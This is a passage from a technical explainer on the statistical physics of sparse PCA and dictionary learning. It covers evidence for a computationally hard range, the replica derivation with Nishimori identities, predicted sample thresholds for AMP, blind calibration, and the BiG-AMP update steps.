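whereas AMP still needs Δ < ρ². At ρ = 0.001, using the exact entropy, the student can in principle tolerate about 30 times as much noise as AMP can. *0-1 phase transitions in sparse spiked matrix estimation* (2019) contains a proof that a one-dimensional formula of this kind remains valid to leading order as ρ tends to zero, if the signal strengthens at a suitable rate. The transition remains sharp in that limit.

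### Evidence that the hard range is real

Researchers have proved that particular kinds of algorithm fail in the hard range, or that a fast algorithm's success there would have implausible consequences. No one has proved that every fast algorithm fails there. The usual theory of computational hardness concerns worst-case inputs, and here the inputs are random.

The simplest class is first-order methods, which repeatedly multiply Y by a function of their earlier estimates. Gradient descent on standard loss functions is one example. *Spin Glass Concepts in Computer Science, Statistics, and Learning* (Montanari, 2026) reviews a theorem that no such method beats the best AMP algorithm in any fixed number of steps. The theorem covers many practical methods but not all polynomial-time algorithms, since some may take many more steps or work in a different way.

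Low-degree polynomials form a broader class. Each entry of the estimate is a polynomial in the entries of Y, with the best possible coefficients. For instance, multiplying a fixed vector by Y ten times gives polynomials of degree ten. Many researchers treat polynomials of degree about log n as a stand-in for all polynomial-time algorithms. In *Equivalence of Approximate Message Passing and Low-Degree Polynomials in Rank-One Matrix Estimation*, Montanari and Wein (2022) proved that when the entries of x have a non-zero average, polynomials of any fixed degree do no better than AMP, but can come arbitrarily close to its error. Their result does not cover degrees that grow like log n, or entries that average to zero.

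In *Degree-o(n) optimality of Approximate Message Passing*, Fu, Jones and colleagues (2026) closed both gaps. They proved that at almost every signal strength, whatever the average, polynomials whose degree grows more slowly than n cannot beat AMP. At the exceptional strengths, such as those where AMP's error jumps, they proved this only for degrees that grow more slowly than n^(1/5). Polynomials of degree of order log n can match AMP, and those of degree proportional to n can approach the Bayes-optimal error.

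By the usual rule of thumb, a polynomial of degree D corresponds to a running time of about n^D. The theorem therefore suggests that beating AMP takes nearly exponential time, not much less than trying every possible x. This is strong evidence, but the rule of thumb is unproven and fails for some other problems. Fu and colleagues also note that low-degree polynomials beat AMP in tensor PCA, where the data form an array with more than two indices. So AMP's optimality has to be checked separately for each model.

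Another kind of evidence for a hard range comes from the planted clique problem, which is to find a fully connected group of k vertices hidden in a random graph with n vertices. Exhaustive search can find the group even when k is only a little larger than 2 log₂ n, but no known fast algorithm works when k is much smaller than √n. Researchers have shown how to convert planted clique problems into sparse PCA problems, so a sufficiently good fast algorithm for sparse PCA would also find hidden cliques. This supports a hard range for sparse PCA, provided that planted clique is hard. However, as Lesieur and colleagues explain, this work concerns finding exactly which entries are non-zero, which is possible only if their fraction tends to zero. It therefore does not locate the threshold at a fixed density such as ρ = 0.1.

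Overlap gaps are a more geometric explanation. In the hard range, the curve in the replica formula has a hump between its two minima. Estimates with an intermediate overlap with the truth are extremely rare in the posterior, so an algorithm that changes its estimate gradually has to cross a region it almost never enters. Ben Arous, Wein and Zadik proved in 2020 that such barriers slow down a natural class of random-walk algorithms for a version of sparse PCA, at least from the worst starting points. Their argument doesn't apply to algorithms that make large jumps or use algebraic structure.

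Given this evidence, AMP very likely marks the practical limit for a single hidden vector in independent Gaussian noise. This is less certain for other kinds of noise. Chen, Skerk and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits for Rectangular Spiked Matrix Models with Rotationally Invariant Noise*, recall that for symmetric matrices with correlated noise, researchers believed one AMP algorithm was optimal until a new version strictly outperformed it.

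### From one direction to thousands

With two or more features, any method that uses only the covariance has the same rotation ambiguity that arises with Gaussian codes. If the features contribute equally to the variance, PCA can find the subspace they span but not the individual directions in it. The fixed-rank theorems are about the error on the product XXᵀ, and a small error there does not guarantee that the student has recovered X.

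Lesieur and colleagues examined r hidden vectors that are all zero in the same positions, like r features that are always active together. As r grows, each position gives more evidence of whether the group is active, and an optimal student can tolerate noise up to Δ = ρ. AMP still works only when Δ < ρ². At ρ = 0.1, the hard range of Δ therefore widens from 0.010–0.015 for one vector to 0.01–0.1 for many. But this model has the rotational symmetry described above, so even an optimal student recovers the vectors only up to a rotation.

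The formula is more stable when the codes are independent, as they are in the planted dictionary. If the codes average to zero and the overlaps between different features vanish, the fixed-rank formula splits into r copies of the rank-one formula. Pourkamali, Barbier and Macris found in 2023 that the rank-one formulas still hold when the number of hidden vectors grows with n, as long as it grows like n raised to a power below one. For example, √n hidden vectors would be 100 when n = 10,000. At such growth rates, the signal affects only a vanishing fraction of the eigenvalues, and the rest still form a semicircle.

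The formulas fail when the number of features grows in proportion to the dimension. *On the phase diagram of extensive-rank symmetric matrix denoising beyond rotational invariance* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2024) explains that in this regime even a weak signal changes the whole histogram of eigenvalues. No single eigenvalue separates from the rest to mark the start of recovery, so the BBP picture no longer applies. The unknown is a full matrix, and the methods that proved the rank-one formula do not carry over directly. *Some observations on the ambivalent role of symmetries in Bayesian inference problems* (Semerjian, 2025) describes the low-rank case as rather well understood, but the current understanding of the proportional case as unsatisfactory.

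Superposition, in which a dictionary has more features than dimensions, falls under the proportional case. The numerical thresholds in this section and the proofs that AMP is optimal do not apply to it.

One could try to apply the rank-one theory to a single feature by treating all the others as noise. That noise is correlated, because the other features raise or lower many neurons' activations together. Chen and colleagues study a model of this general type, with a single pair of hidden vectors in a noise matrix that has arbitrary singular values and uniformly random singular vectors. They use the replica method to predict the optimal error, and show that their equations have the same solutions as the state evolution of a suitably modified AMP. Where the solution is unique, this supports the view that AMP is optimal. One of their examples has several solutions and a hard range. These predictions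 have not yet been proved.

Treating the other features as noise would probably underestimate what a student can achieve. A student that has learned some of the other features can subtract their contributions and estimate the remaining ones more accurately, but it cannot learn random noise. The rank-one theory still offers a mechanism to look for in the full problem, in which a curve has two minima and the algorithm stops at the worse one. Finding out whether a large dictionary behaves the same way requires calculating the errors in F and X together.

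## The replica calculation for an unknown dictionary

When the number of features grows in proportion to the dimension, the student has to estimate the whole dictionary and all its codes together. Five physicists predicted the resulting errors in four papers. The first, *Statistical Mechanics of Dictionary Learning* (Sakata and Kabashima, 2012), treats a student that fits the data by least squares and allows only a fixed number of non-zero codes. Two papers from 2013 independently treat the Bayes-optimal student: *Sample Complexity of Bayesian Optimal Dictionary Learning* (Sakata and Kabashima) and *Phase Diagram and Approximate Message Passing for Blind Calibration and Dictionary Learning* (Krzakala, Mézard and Zdeborová). The two groups then collaborated on the fourth, the long paper by Kabashima and colleagues.

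All four papers use the replica method and let d, N and P go to infinity with α and π fixed. The calculation is simplest for the Bayes-optimal student when, as in the planted model, the dictionary is Gaussian and the sparse codes are Bernoulli–Gaussian.

### The partition function

The calculation starts from the normalising constant of the posterior for F and X,

Z(Y) = ∫ P(F) P(X) P(Y | FX) dF dX,

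which physicists call the partition function. It is also the probability density of the data under the model. The average of log Z gives the mutual information between the data and the hidden matrices, and the errors follow from that, as they did for a single feature.

The calculation must average log Z rather than Z. Z is typically of size e raised to a multiple of N², so a few extremely rare datasets can dominate its average. For example, suppose Z is a product of 100 independent factors, each equally likely to be 1.5 or 0.5. The average of Z is exactly 1, but a typical product has about 50 factors of each kind, so its value is about 0.75⁵⁰, which is less than one millionth. The average of log Z is −14.4, which is the log of that typical value.

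For large N, physicists expect (log Z)/N² to be nearly the same for almost every dataset, a property called self-averaging. If so, its average over datasets is close to its value for the student's dataset. Zdeborová and Krzakala note that self-averaging is usually hard to prove.

### The replica identity

Averages of logarithms are hard to compute, while averages of whole-number powers are often manageable. The replica method connects them through the identity

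average of log Z = limit as n → 0 of (1/n) log(average of Zⁿ).

In the toy case, the average of Zⁿ is [(1.5ⁿ + 0.5ⁿ)/2]¹⁰⁰. As n goes to zero, the logarithm of this average divided by n tends to 100 × (log 1.5 + log 0.5)/2 = −14.4, which is the average of log Z.

When n is a whole number, Zⁿ is the partition function of n copies, or replicas, of the student's problem. The copies share the data Y, but each has its own candidate dictionary Fᵃ and codes Xᵃ. The plan is to average Zⁿ over Y for whole numbers n, find a formula in n, and then let n go to zero in that formula. In the toy case the formula holds for every real n. In dictionary learning, nobody has justified extending it from whole numbers to zero. The calculation also takes N to infinity before n goes to zero, which reverses the order in the identity.

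The average over Y has a convenient form. In the Bayes-optimal setting the density of Y is Z(Y), so

average of Zⁿ = ∫ Z(Y)ⁿ⁺¹ dY.

The true F and X therefore enter as one more copy, numbered 0, on the same footing as the other n.

Averaging over Y couples the copies, because they all have to explain the same data. Write zᵃ for the value that copy a predicts for one entry of Y. Integrating over that entry leaves, apart from a constant, the weight

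exp[ −Σ (zᵃ − zᵇ)² / (2(n + 1)Δ) ], summing over pairs of copies.

With little noise, only copies that make almost identical predictions contribute much.

### Overlaps between copies

These predictions depend on a vast number of unknowns. The calculation summarises the unknowns by how similar each pair of copies is, using two overlaps:

q_F(a, b) = (1/d) Σ Fᵃ_μi Fᵇ_μi

q_X(a, b) = (1/NP) Σ Xᵃ_il Xᵇ_il

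The sums run over all matrix entries. The overlap is 1 for identical dictionaries and 0 for unrelated ones. For codes, these values are ρ and 0. The infinitesimal hint about the true F fixes the order and signs of the columns. Without it, a perfect copy of F with shuffled columns would appear unrelated to F.

The integral over all the matrices then splits into two factors. The first is the prior probability that the copies have given overlaps, which can be computed separately for F and X because they are independent under the prior. The second is the average weight from the data for copies with those overlaps. Both factors are exponential in N², while the number of overlaps stays fixed as N grows. One set of overlaps therefore dominates the integral, and the total exponent is stationary there.

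### The Gaussian step

To find the average weight, the calculation needs the joint distribution of the predictions

zᵃ_μl = Σᵢ Fᵃ_μi Xᵃ_il.

Each entry of the product is a sum of N small terms, so by the central limit theorem its n + 1 copies should be jointly Gaussian, with covariance q_F(a, b) q_X(a, b). All four papers make the stronger assumption that all dP entries are jointly Gaussian, with no correlation between different entries. The average weight then becomes a single-entry average raised to the power dP, which is easy to compute.

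The whole result depends on this assumption. The central limit theorem covers any fixed number of entries, but here the number grows as N². Entries in the same row of FX share a row of the dictionary, and entries in the same column share a set of codes. The resulting dependence between any two entries is weak, but there are very many pairs. *Perturbative construction of mean-field equations in extensive-rank matrix factorization and denoising* (Maillard, Krzakala and colleagues, 2022) showed that the assumption is false, so the equations that follow are only an approximation.

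The problem does not come up when the dictionary is known, because each sample can then be solved separately. For a single sample and a Gaussian dictionary, the predictions really are Gaussian and independent once the codes are fixed.

### Replica symmetry

Taking n to zero requires a formula that makes sense when n is not a whole number, and a table of overlaps between n copies does not. The usual solution is the replica-symmetric assumption that no copy is special. For the dictionary this leaves three numbers:

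- m_F, the overlap of any copy with the truth
- q_F, the overlap between any two copies
- Q_F, the overlap of a copy with itself

The codes have the matching numbers m_X, q_X and Q_X. Each of the six numbers has an auxiliary variable that enforces its value, so the problem for a general student has twelve unknowns. The exponent is now an ordinary function of n, and its slope at n = 0 gives the average of log Z.

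Replica symmetry can fail because the posterior may break up into many separate clusters, in which case two samples from it overlap more if they come from the same cluster. Sakata and Kabashima found that the replica-symmetric solution for their least-squares student was unstable, and they could only speculate that their estimate of the number of samples needed was an upper bound.

### The Nishimori identities

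A set of identities named after the physicist Hidetoshi Nishimori prevents this for the Bayes-optimal student. Suppose a teacher draws X⁰ and the dictionary, generates Y, and gives Y to a student, who draws a sample X from the posterior. By the definition of conditional probability, the true X⁰ also follows the posterior given Y. So, given Y, X⁰ and X are independent draws from the same distribution, and swapping them changes no average.

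Write ⟨X⟩ for the posterior mean of a code. The average product of the truth and one sample is then equal to the average product of two samples:

average of X⁰⟨X⟩ = average of ⟨X⟩².

The left side is m_X and the right side is q_X, so the two are equal. A single sample must also have the same mean square as the truth, which gives Q_X = ρ. The same argument gives q_F = m_F and Q_F = 1. Only m_F and m_X remain unknown, and they determine the errors:

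error in the codes = ρ − 2m_X + q_X = ρ − m_X

error in the dictionary = 1 − m_F

The dictionary error here is measured after multiplying F by √N, so that its entries have variance one.

Kabashima and colleagues point out that the average of ⟨X⟩² can be computed without knowing the truth. A Bayes-optimal student can therefore work out its own error from its estimates, but this is not reliable if the student assumes the wrong distributions.

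The identities also support replica symmetry. Physicists expect the overlap between a posterior sample and the truth to take a single value in a large system. Two posterior samples must then have that same overlap with each other, which rules out several clusters with different overlaps.

### The closed equations

With Gaussian noise, a Gaussian dictionary and Bernoulli–Gaussian codes, everything reduces to the following equations:

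V = Δ + ρ − m_F m_X

τ_X² = V / (α m_F)  and  m_X = average of η(x + τ_X z)²

τ_F² = V / (π m_X)  and  m_F = 1 / (1 + τ_F²)

Here x is a random code, z is a standard Gaussian, and η is the same posterior-mean denoiser as in the known-dictionary problem, with τ set to τ_X.

V is the average squared error when the student predicts an entry of Y from its current estimates. The signal in each entry has variance ρ, of which the estimates explain m_F m_X. The remaining ρ − m_F m_X acts as noise on top of Δ.

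The second line means that estimating a code is like observing it once with added Gaussian noise of variance τ_X². The code affects all d entries of its sample through a column whose estimated squared length is α m_F. Combining those d entries gives the formula for τ_X². If the dictionary is known, m_F = 1 and the formula becomes (Δ + E)/α, the same as in compressed sensing.

The third line applies the same idea to the dictionary. Each entry of F affects one entry of every sample, so the P samples provide P noisy readings of it, which are more useful when the codes are better known. The best estimate of a Gaussian variable with variance one, read through noise of variance τ_F², has a mean squared error of τ_F²/(1 + τ_F²), which gives the formula for m_F.

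Extra samples therefore improve the dictionary estimate directly, but they improve the code estimates only through the dictionary, because each sample adds N new codes to estimate.

Kabashima and colleagues also derived the same equations by tracking the average progress of an AMP algorithm that estimates F and X together. They took the agreement as evidence that the equations were exact. Maillard and colleagues explain that the second derivation also neglects correlations, so the agreement is not an independent check.

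### Running the equations

We return to the small example, with α = 0.5, ρ = 0.2, Δ = 0.001 and π = 10. A student with no information has m_F = m_X = 0, which is always a solution of the equations because without a hint nothing distinguishes one feature from another. So we start with a slight hint, m_F = 0.01, and update the codes first and then the dictionary.

Initially V = 0.201, so the codes are read through noise of variance 0.201/(0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 40. This is far larger than the codes themselves, and m_X rises only to 0.001. The dictionary noise is then about 0.201/(10 × 0.001) ≈ 20, which gives m_F = 0.047. In the second round, the noise on the codes falls to 8.6 and that on the dictionary to 4.3. The full run looks like this:

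| Round | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m_X (at most 0.2) | 0 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.019 | 0.056 | 0.092 | 0.117 | 0.198 |
| m_F (at most 1) | 0.01 | 0.047 | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.998 |

A better estimate of either the codes or the dictionary improves the estimate of the other. The final error is about 0.002 for each, comparable to the noise.

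While both overlaps are small, each round multiplies the hint by approximately

απρ² / (Δ + ρ)²,

or 4.95 in this example. If this factor is below one, a slight hint dies away and the student learns nothing.

The updates can also stop partway. With only 600 samples (π = 3) and lower noise (Δ = 0.0001), the factor is 1.5, so the hint still grows, but the updates converge to m_F = 0.65 and m_X = 0.089. The error in the codes is still 0.111, more than half of its starting value. A second solution is very close to the truth, with an error of about 0.0003, but the updates reach it only from a much better starting point. Sakata and Kabashima call the first kind of solution "middle", the second "success", and the solution at zero "failure".

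### Choosing between solutions

As with a known dictionary, the solution with the largest free entropy gives the MMSE. Here the free entropy is the average of (log Z)/N². Leaving out constants that are the same for all solutions, it is

φ = −(απ/2) log V
  + (α/2) [ (1 − m_F)/τ_F² − log(1 + 1/τ_F²) ]
  + π [ (ρ − m_X)/(2τ_X²) − i(1/τ_X²) ].

Here i is the single-entry mutual information from the one-feature formula, now applied to one code. The three lines come from the dP entries of the data, the dN entries of the dictionary and the NP codes. Dividing those numbers by N² gives the factors απ, α and π.

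The first line favours solutions that predict the data accurately. The logarithm in the second line and the information term in the third work against it. They measure how precisely a solution pins down each unknown, and a more precise solution occupies a smaller share of the prior. The remaining two terms come from holding the overlaps fixed while counting, and they make φ stationary exactly where the closed equations hold. (The simplified version of this formula in Kabashima and colleagues has its overall sign reversed, while the one in Krzakala and colleagues has the right sign.)

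The size of φ matters because a region of candidate solutions has a posterior weight of about e raised to N²φ. For 600 samples, evaluating the formula at two noise levels gives:

| Noise Δ | φ, middle solution | φ, success solution | Smallest possible error in the codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.22 | 1.17 | 0.11 |
| 0.00001 | 1.22 | 1.50 | 0.00002 |

At the higher noise level, φ is 0.05 higher at the middle solution than near the truth. Because N² is 40,000, the middle solution outweighs the region around the truth by a factor of roughly e²⁰⁰⁰, so the student's best estimate is poor even with unlimited computation. Reducing the noise tenfold barely changes the middle solution, but it raises φ near the truth enough to reverse the order, and the smallest possible error falls to about 0.00002.

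AMP does not benefit from this reversal. According to Krzakala and colleagues, it is equivalent to steepest ascent on φ. When it starts from a slight hint, it therefore stops at the middle solution at both noise levels.

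## The predicted phase diagram for dictionary learning

Solving the coupled equations for different values of α, ρ, π and Δ predicts where a student can recover the dictionary and where AMP can. The equations are only approximate, as Maillard and colleagues showed, so a threshold given below as 3.84 may differ from the true one, even though it solves the equations accurately.

### Counting equations and unknowns

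One limit needs no statistical physics. Without noise, the dP entries of Y give dP equations. The unknowns are the dN entries of the dictionary and the ρNP non-zero codes. Even a student who already knew which codes are non-zero could not solve for more unknowns than there are equations, so exact recovery requires

dP > dN + ρNP.

Dividing by N² gives απ > α + ρπ, or

π > π* = α / (α − ρ), provided that α > ρ.

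In the small example, each sample provides 100 equations and adds 40 unknown codes. That leaves 60 equations per sample to determine the dictionary's 20,000 entries, so the student needs at least 333 samples (π* ≈ 1.67). If ρ is larger than α, each sample adds more unknowns than equations, and no number of samples is enough.

### Why the bound is also the predicted threshold

Counting shows that fewer samples cannot suffice, but not that this many do. For that, suppose the noise is zero and the student's estimates are already almost perfect, so that the prediction error V is tiny. According to the closed equations, the next error in the codes is then ρV/α, almost all of it on the active codes, and the next error in the dictionary is V/(πρ). The new prediction error is the code error plus ρ times the dictionary error:

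V_new = (ρ/α + 1/π) V.

The first term in the bracket equals ρNP/dP and the second equals dN/dP. Their sum is the number of unknowns divided by the number of equations. When it is below one, small errors shrink to zero and perfect recovery is a stable solution, which happens exactly when π > π*. (The dictionary update printed by Kabashima and colleagues has απ where their equations give ρπ, and only ρπ leads to their stated threshold.)

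A stable solution is not necessarily the one with the most posterior weight, so the free entropy has to be checked too. As V goes to zero, it approaches

φ ≈ ½ (απ − α − ρπ) log(1/V).

Each equation that the solution satisfies adds ½ log(1/V) to φ, and each unknown that it determines subtracts the same amount. Above π*, φ therefore grows without limit for this solution as V approaches zero, while it stays finite for every other solution. The smallest possible error is therefore zero once the equations outnumber the unknowns.

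At α = 0.5 and ρ = 0.2, π* corresponds to 333 samples. Just below that number, the only stable solution carries no information, so even an optimal student learns nothing about the individual features. Just above it, the student recovers all of them exactly.

### The claim that O(N) samples suffice

Sakata and Kabashima presented this in 2013 as a result about sample complexity, the number of samples needed to identify the dictionary. They concluded that a number proportional to N is enough whenever α > ρ. The constant of proportionality, π*, becomes large as ρ approaches α.

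The predicted number of samples was far below what anyone had proved sufficient. An early guarantee by Aharon and colleagues, cited in the paper, requires (k + 1) times as many samples as there are ways to choose k features out of N, where k is the number of active features. With 40 active features out of 200, that is about 10^44 samples. A later guarantee, also cited there, holds for almost all dictionaries and needs a number of samples proportional to dN, but it covers only much sparser codes.

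Sakata and Kabashima's claim comes from the replica method and is not a theorem. It also assumes that the student uses the right probability model. Their earlier least-squares student, which only limits the number of non-zero codes, also succeeds with a number of samples proportional to N, but needs noticeably more dimensions at the same sparsity. It needs more dimensions than the equations predict for Bayes-optimal AMP, even though the least-squares student has unlimited computation.

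A modest mistake about the sparsity does less harm. The perfect solution existed for students that assumed 0.8, 1 and 1.5 times the true ρ, but the student with the correct value had the lowest error over the whole range of sample sizes.

### When a slight hint grows

AMP has to find the perfect solution starting from almost nothing. With m_F and m_X both close to zero, V is about Δ + ρ, and each code is read through very large noise τ_X². The best estimate of the code is then roughly ρ/τ_X² times the reading, and its mean square is ρ²/τ_X². This gives

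m_X ≈ αρ² m_F / (Δ + ρ)  and  m_F ≈ π m_X / (Δ + ρ).

Together these give the growth factor per round that appeared earlier, απρ²/(Δ + ρ)². It exceeds one, so that the hint grows, only if

π > π_F = (Δ + ρ)² / (αρ²).

Without noise, this is 1/α, or N²/d samples. In the small example, that is 400 samples, compared with 333 for an optimal student.

The formula is closely related to the BBP transition for a single hidden direction. In the planted model, each feature direction has a squared length of about α. If we treat all the other features as independent noise of variance ρ, added to the measurement noise Δ, the rule for when PCA detects a single feature gives exactly π_F.

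There is reason to doubt π_F, because the other features are not independent noise and PCA cannot separate equally strong features. The problem is clearest at ρ = 1, where rotational symmetry makes F impossible to identify, yet the equations still predict that a slight hint grows and that the student learns F completely as the number of samples increases. The counting bound is more trustworthy as a necessary condition because it doesn't depend on the replica equations.

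Within the theory, π_F is a lower bound on the spinodal πs, because AMP cannot succeed if its hint dies away. Kabashima and colleagues used it to show that there is a hard region between π* and π_F. But π_F exceeds π* only when

ρ < α(1 − α),

which at α = 0.5 means ρ < 0.25. For denser codes, the hint starts to grow before exact recovery is possible even in principle, and one has to look at the full equations to see whether a hard region exists.

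### Where AMP succeeds

Even when the hint grows, AMP can stop at the middle solution. Sakata and Kabashima found that at α = 0.5 and ρ = 0.2 this solution disappears only at π = 3.841, almost twice π_F. The next table gives the errors at which the equations predict AMP will stop in the noiseless small example.

| Samples | π | Error in the codes (at most 0.2) | Error in the dictionary (at most 1) |
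|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 500 | 2.5 | 0.15 | 0.61 |
| 600 | 3 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| 700 | 3.5 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| just under 768 | 3.84 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| more than 768 | above 3.84 | 0 | 0 |

So the hard region runs from 333 to 768 samples, but AMP still learns a good deal about the dictionary in the upper half of that range.

The size of the gap depends strongly on sparsity. Solving the same equations for other values of ρ, still with α = 0.5 and no noise, gives the following thresholds in samples per feature.

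| ρ | π*, possible in principle | π_F, a hint grows | πs, AMP succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.11 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 0.10 | 1.25 | 2 | 2.04 |
| 0.15 | 1.43 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0.20 | 1.67 | 2 | 3.84 |
| 0.25 | 2.00 | 2 | 7.0 |
| approaching 0.317 | 2.73 | 2 | grows without limit |

For very sparse codes, π_F almost entirely determines when AMP succeeds, because once the hint starts to grow, almost nothing stops it. At ρ = 0.1, AMP's error stays within about 2% of its starting value until π ≈ 2.04 and then drops to zero. This makes the transition harder to anticipate than at ρ = 0.2, since a researcher who adds samples gradually would see almost no progress until AMP succeeded.

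As ρ goes to zero, AMP needs π = 2, which is 1/α here, while the information-theoretic threshold falls to π = 1. Kabashima and colleagues call this gap striking. When the codes are extremely sparse, determining them uses up almost none of the equations, so one sample per feature is enough in principle. But AMP still needs 1/α samples per feature, and this number grows with the amount of superposition. With ten features per dimension, AMP needs at least ten samples per feature, however sparse the codes are.

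At the other end of the table, πs diverges as ρ approaches 0.317, AMP's limit with a known dictionary. Extra samples help only by improving the estimate of the dictionary, so they cannot help AMP beyond this density. Between 0.317 and 0.5, the predicted hard region therefore extends to arbitrarily large numbers of samples.

For densities below 0.317, the equations predict that AMP succeeds at a finite πs with no prior knowledge of F. Kabashima and colleagues print this limiting value as "< 0", which is evidently a misprint for "< ∞", because the number of samples can't be negative and they describe the limit in the same sentence as "well defined and finite".

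### How noise changes the transition

At low noise the errors still jump, as they do with a known dictionary, but to a small value proportional to Δ instead of to zero. When Δ is very small, the prediction error at the good solution is

V = Δ / (1 − ρ/α − 1/π).

At α = 0.5 and ρ = 0.2, this equals 2Δ with ten samples per feature and 10Δ with two. Noise is therefore most harmful near π*, where there are hardly any spare equations to average it out.

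It also moves the thresholds, though not equally. For α = 0.5 and ρ = 0.2, the equations give:

| Noise Δ | Noise as a share of the signal variance | Smallest possible error jumps at | AMP's error jumps at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | π = 1.67 | π = 3.84 |
| 0.0001 | 0.05% | π ≈ 3.1 | π ≈ 3.87 |
| 0.001 | 0.5% | π ≈ 4.2, barely a jump | π ≈ 4.2, barely a jump |
| 0.01 | 5% | no jump | no jump |

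Noise of one part in two thousand nearly doubles the number of samples that an optimal student needs, but raises AMP's requirement by less than 1%. The noiseless prediction of 1.67 is therefore very sensitive to noise. Most of the hard region disappears because the problem becomes impossible there, not because AMP improves.

The small example, with Δ = 0.001, is close to the point where the transition vanishes. Its code error falls steeply but almost continuously, from about 0.04 to 0.007 between roughly 820 and 870 samples. At Δ = 0.01, Kabashima and colleagues found a smooth curve, and AMP reached the smallest possible error for every number of samples. Zdeborová and Krzakala point out that physicists expect this, because disorder generally weakens or removes abrupt transitions.

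With noise, rarer features also take more samples to learn, as in the single-feature problem, because π_F depends on Δ/ρ. If Δ = 0.001, reducing ρ from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises π_F a hundredfold, from 1.21/α to 121/α.

### Blind calibration: starting from a rough dictionary

Between a known and an unknown dictionary lies a problem called blind calibration, in which the student receives a noisy copy of the dictionary,

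F′ = (F + √η W) / √(1 + η).

Here W is random noise with the same distribution as F. At η = 0 the student knows F exactly, and as η goes to infinity the problem becomes dictionary learning. (Other authors use the name for a smaller problem. Gabrié, Barbier and colleagues (2019), in *Blind calibration for compressed sensing*, assume that F is known and that only a property of each sensor, such as its gain, is not.)

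A student could accept the rough copy and estimate the codes from it. Krzakala, Mézard and Zdeborová (2013) analysed this option in *Compressed Sensing under Matrix Uncertainty*. The errors in F′ act like additional measurement noise, so they limit how accurate the codes can be. As with ordinary noise, a little uncertainty greatly reduced the range of sparsities in which good recovery is possible, but hardly moved the threshold for AMP. Their simulations with 20,000 codes agreed with the predictions.

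In blind calibration, the student also uses the samples to correct F′. The replica equations need only two changes. AMP starts from m_F = 1/(1 + η) instead of from a tiny hint, and the dictionary update becomes

m_F = 1 − 1 / (1 + 1/η + 1/τ_F²).

Without noise, the threshold π* is the same for every η above zero, so an optimal student needs as many samples with a rough copy as with no copy. The rough copy gives only the first few digits of each entry of F, but exact recovery requires all of them, so each entry still counts as one unknown. If there is measurement noise and η is no larger than Δ, correcting the copy is unnecessary, and the limit becomes ρ < α, as for a known dictionary.

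AMP benefits much more from the copy. At α = 0.5 and ρ = 0.2, solving the equations without noise gives a threshold of about 3.6 samples per feature for η = 1, where the copy contains as much noise as signal, and about 2.5 for η = 0.1. As η goes to zero, the threshold falls to π* and the hard region closes. This supports the view that the barrier is finding a good starting point. However, no copy helps once ρ reaches 0.317, because AMP would then fail even with the exact dictionary.

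For very sparse codes, even a poor copy of the true dictionary changes how AMP behaves. At ρ = 0.05, Kabashima and colleagues found an abrupt change at η ≈ 68, where the correlation between the two is only about 0.12. With a worse copy, AMP's error stays near its starting value until it suddenly collapses, while with a better one the error is already fairly low before the final jump.

Blind calibration is also where the 2013 theory had some experimental support. In their paper on it, Krzakala and colleagues ran AMP with η = 0.0001 and η = 0.01 and almost no measurement noise. Its errors closely matched the predictions when there were few samples per feature. With more samples, they exceeded the predictions by an amount roughly proportional to η/N. Larger matrices reduce this discrepancy, but it grows with η, and in dictionary learning η is infinite. Krzakala and colleagues reported that they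 could not yet solve dictionary learning efficiently with their algorithm.

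## Message-passing algorithms that estimate dictionary and codes together

The predicted thresholds for AMP apply to an algorithm that improves its estimates of the dictionary and the codes together. Two groups published such algorithms in 2013. Krzakala and colleagues derived theirs alongside their replica calculation but could not get it to learn dictionaries. Parker, Schniter and Cevher derived nearly the same updates in *Bilinear Generalized Approximate Message Passing* (2013). Their algorithm, BiG-AMP, added several safeguards against divergence and recovered dictionaries from random starting points.

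### What the algorithm stores

Both derivations start from belief propagation, in which each unknown exchanges messages with every data entry it influences. Each message is a probability distribution. The small example has 200 features, 100 dimensions and 2,000 samples, so each round would involve 80 million messages in each direction.

Two approximations make this manageable. First, as in the replica calculation, the derivations treat each entry of FX as Gaussian, which reduces each message to a mean and a variance. Second, the messages from one unknown to different data entries are almost identical, so a single mean and variance can replace them all, with correction terms for the small differences. That leaves 420,000 means and 420,000 variances, one of each for every entry of F and X.

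A further simplification, which Parker and colleagues call scalar variances, keeps only the average variance of each matrix. These averages are denoted v_F and v_X, and the matrices of means are denoted F̂ and X̂.

### One round of updates

With scalar variances and Gaussian noise, one round of BiG-AMP consists of the following steps, where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix.

1. Compute the residual, the part of the data that the current estimates do not explain.

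   U = Y − F̂X̂

2. Compute how large the squared prediction error should be, given the current uncertainty.

   A = v_X‖F̂‖²/d + v_F‖X̂‖²/P

   V = Δ + A + N v_F v_X

3. Add back part of the previous round's corrected residual.

   S = U + (A / V_old) S_old

4. Use S to obtain a noisy reading of every code, with noise variance NV/‖F̂‖².

   R_X = (1 − c_F) X̂ + (N/‖F̂‖²) F̂ᵀS, where c_F = dN v_F/‖F̂‖²

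5. Do the same for every entry of the dictionary, with noise variance NV/‖X̂‖².

   R_F = (1 − c_X) F̂ + (N/‖X̂‖²) SX̂ᵀ, where c_X = NP v_X/‖X̂‖²

6. Replace each estimate by its posterior mean given its reading, and set v_X and v_F to the average posterior variances.

The round repeats until the residual hardly changes. For sparse codes, step 6 applies the same denoiser η as in compressed sensing. For a Gaussian dictionary, step 6 multiplies every reading by the same factor. V is the prediction error from the replica equations. The noise variances in steps 4 and 5 are τ_X² and τ_F² from those equations, with τ_F² divided by N because the entries of F are smaller.

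The version by Krzakala and colleagues differs mainly in step 2, where it uses the observed average of S² instead of calculating V from the variances.

Most of the computation is in the three matrix products F̂X̂, F̂ᵀS and SX̂ᵀ. Each takes dNP multiplications, or 40 million in the small example. The full version of BiG-AMP, with a separate variance for every entry, needs ten such products per round.

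### The correction terms

Step 3 is the Onsager correction. If the dictionary is known, v_F is zero and the step reduces to the one in compressed sensing.

The terms c_F and c_X are new. Step 5 mixes a multiple of SX̂ᵀ into the dictionary estimate, so F̂ already contains some of each sample's residual. When step 4 multiplies F̂ᵀ by S, that part of F̂ adds a copy of the old code estimates to the new readings. Subtracting c_F X̂ removes the copy, and c_X does the same for the dictionary.

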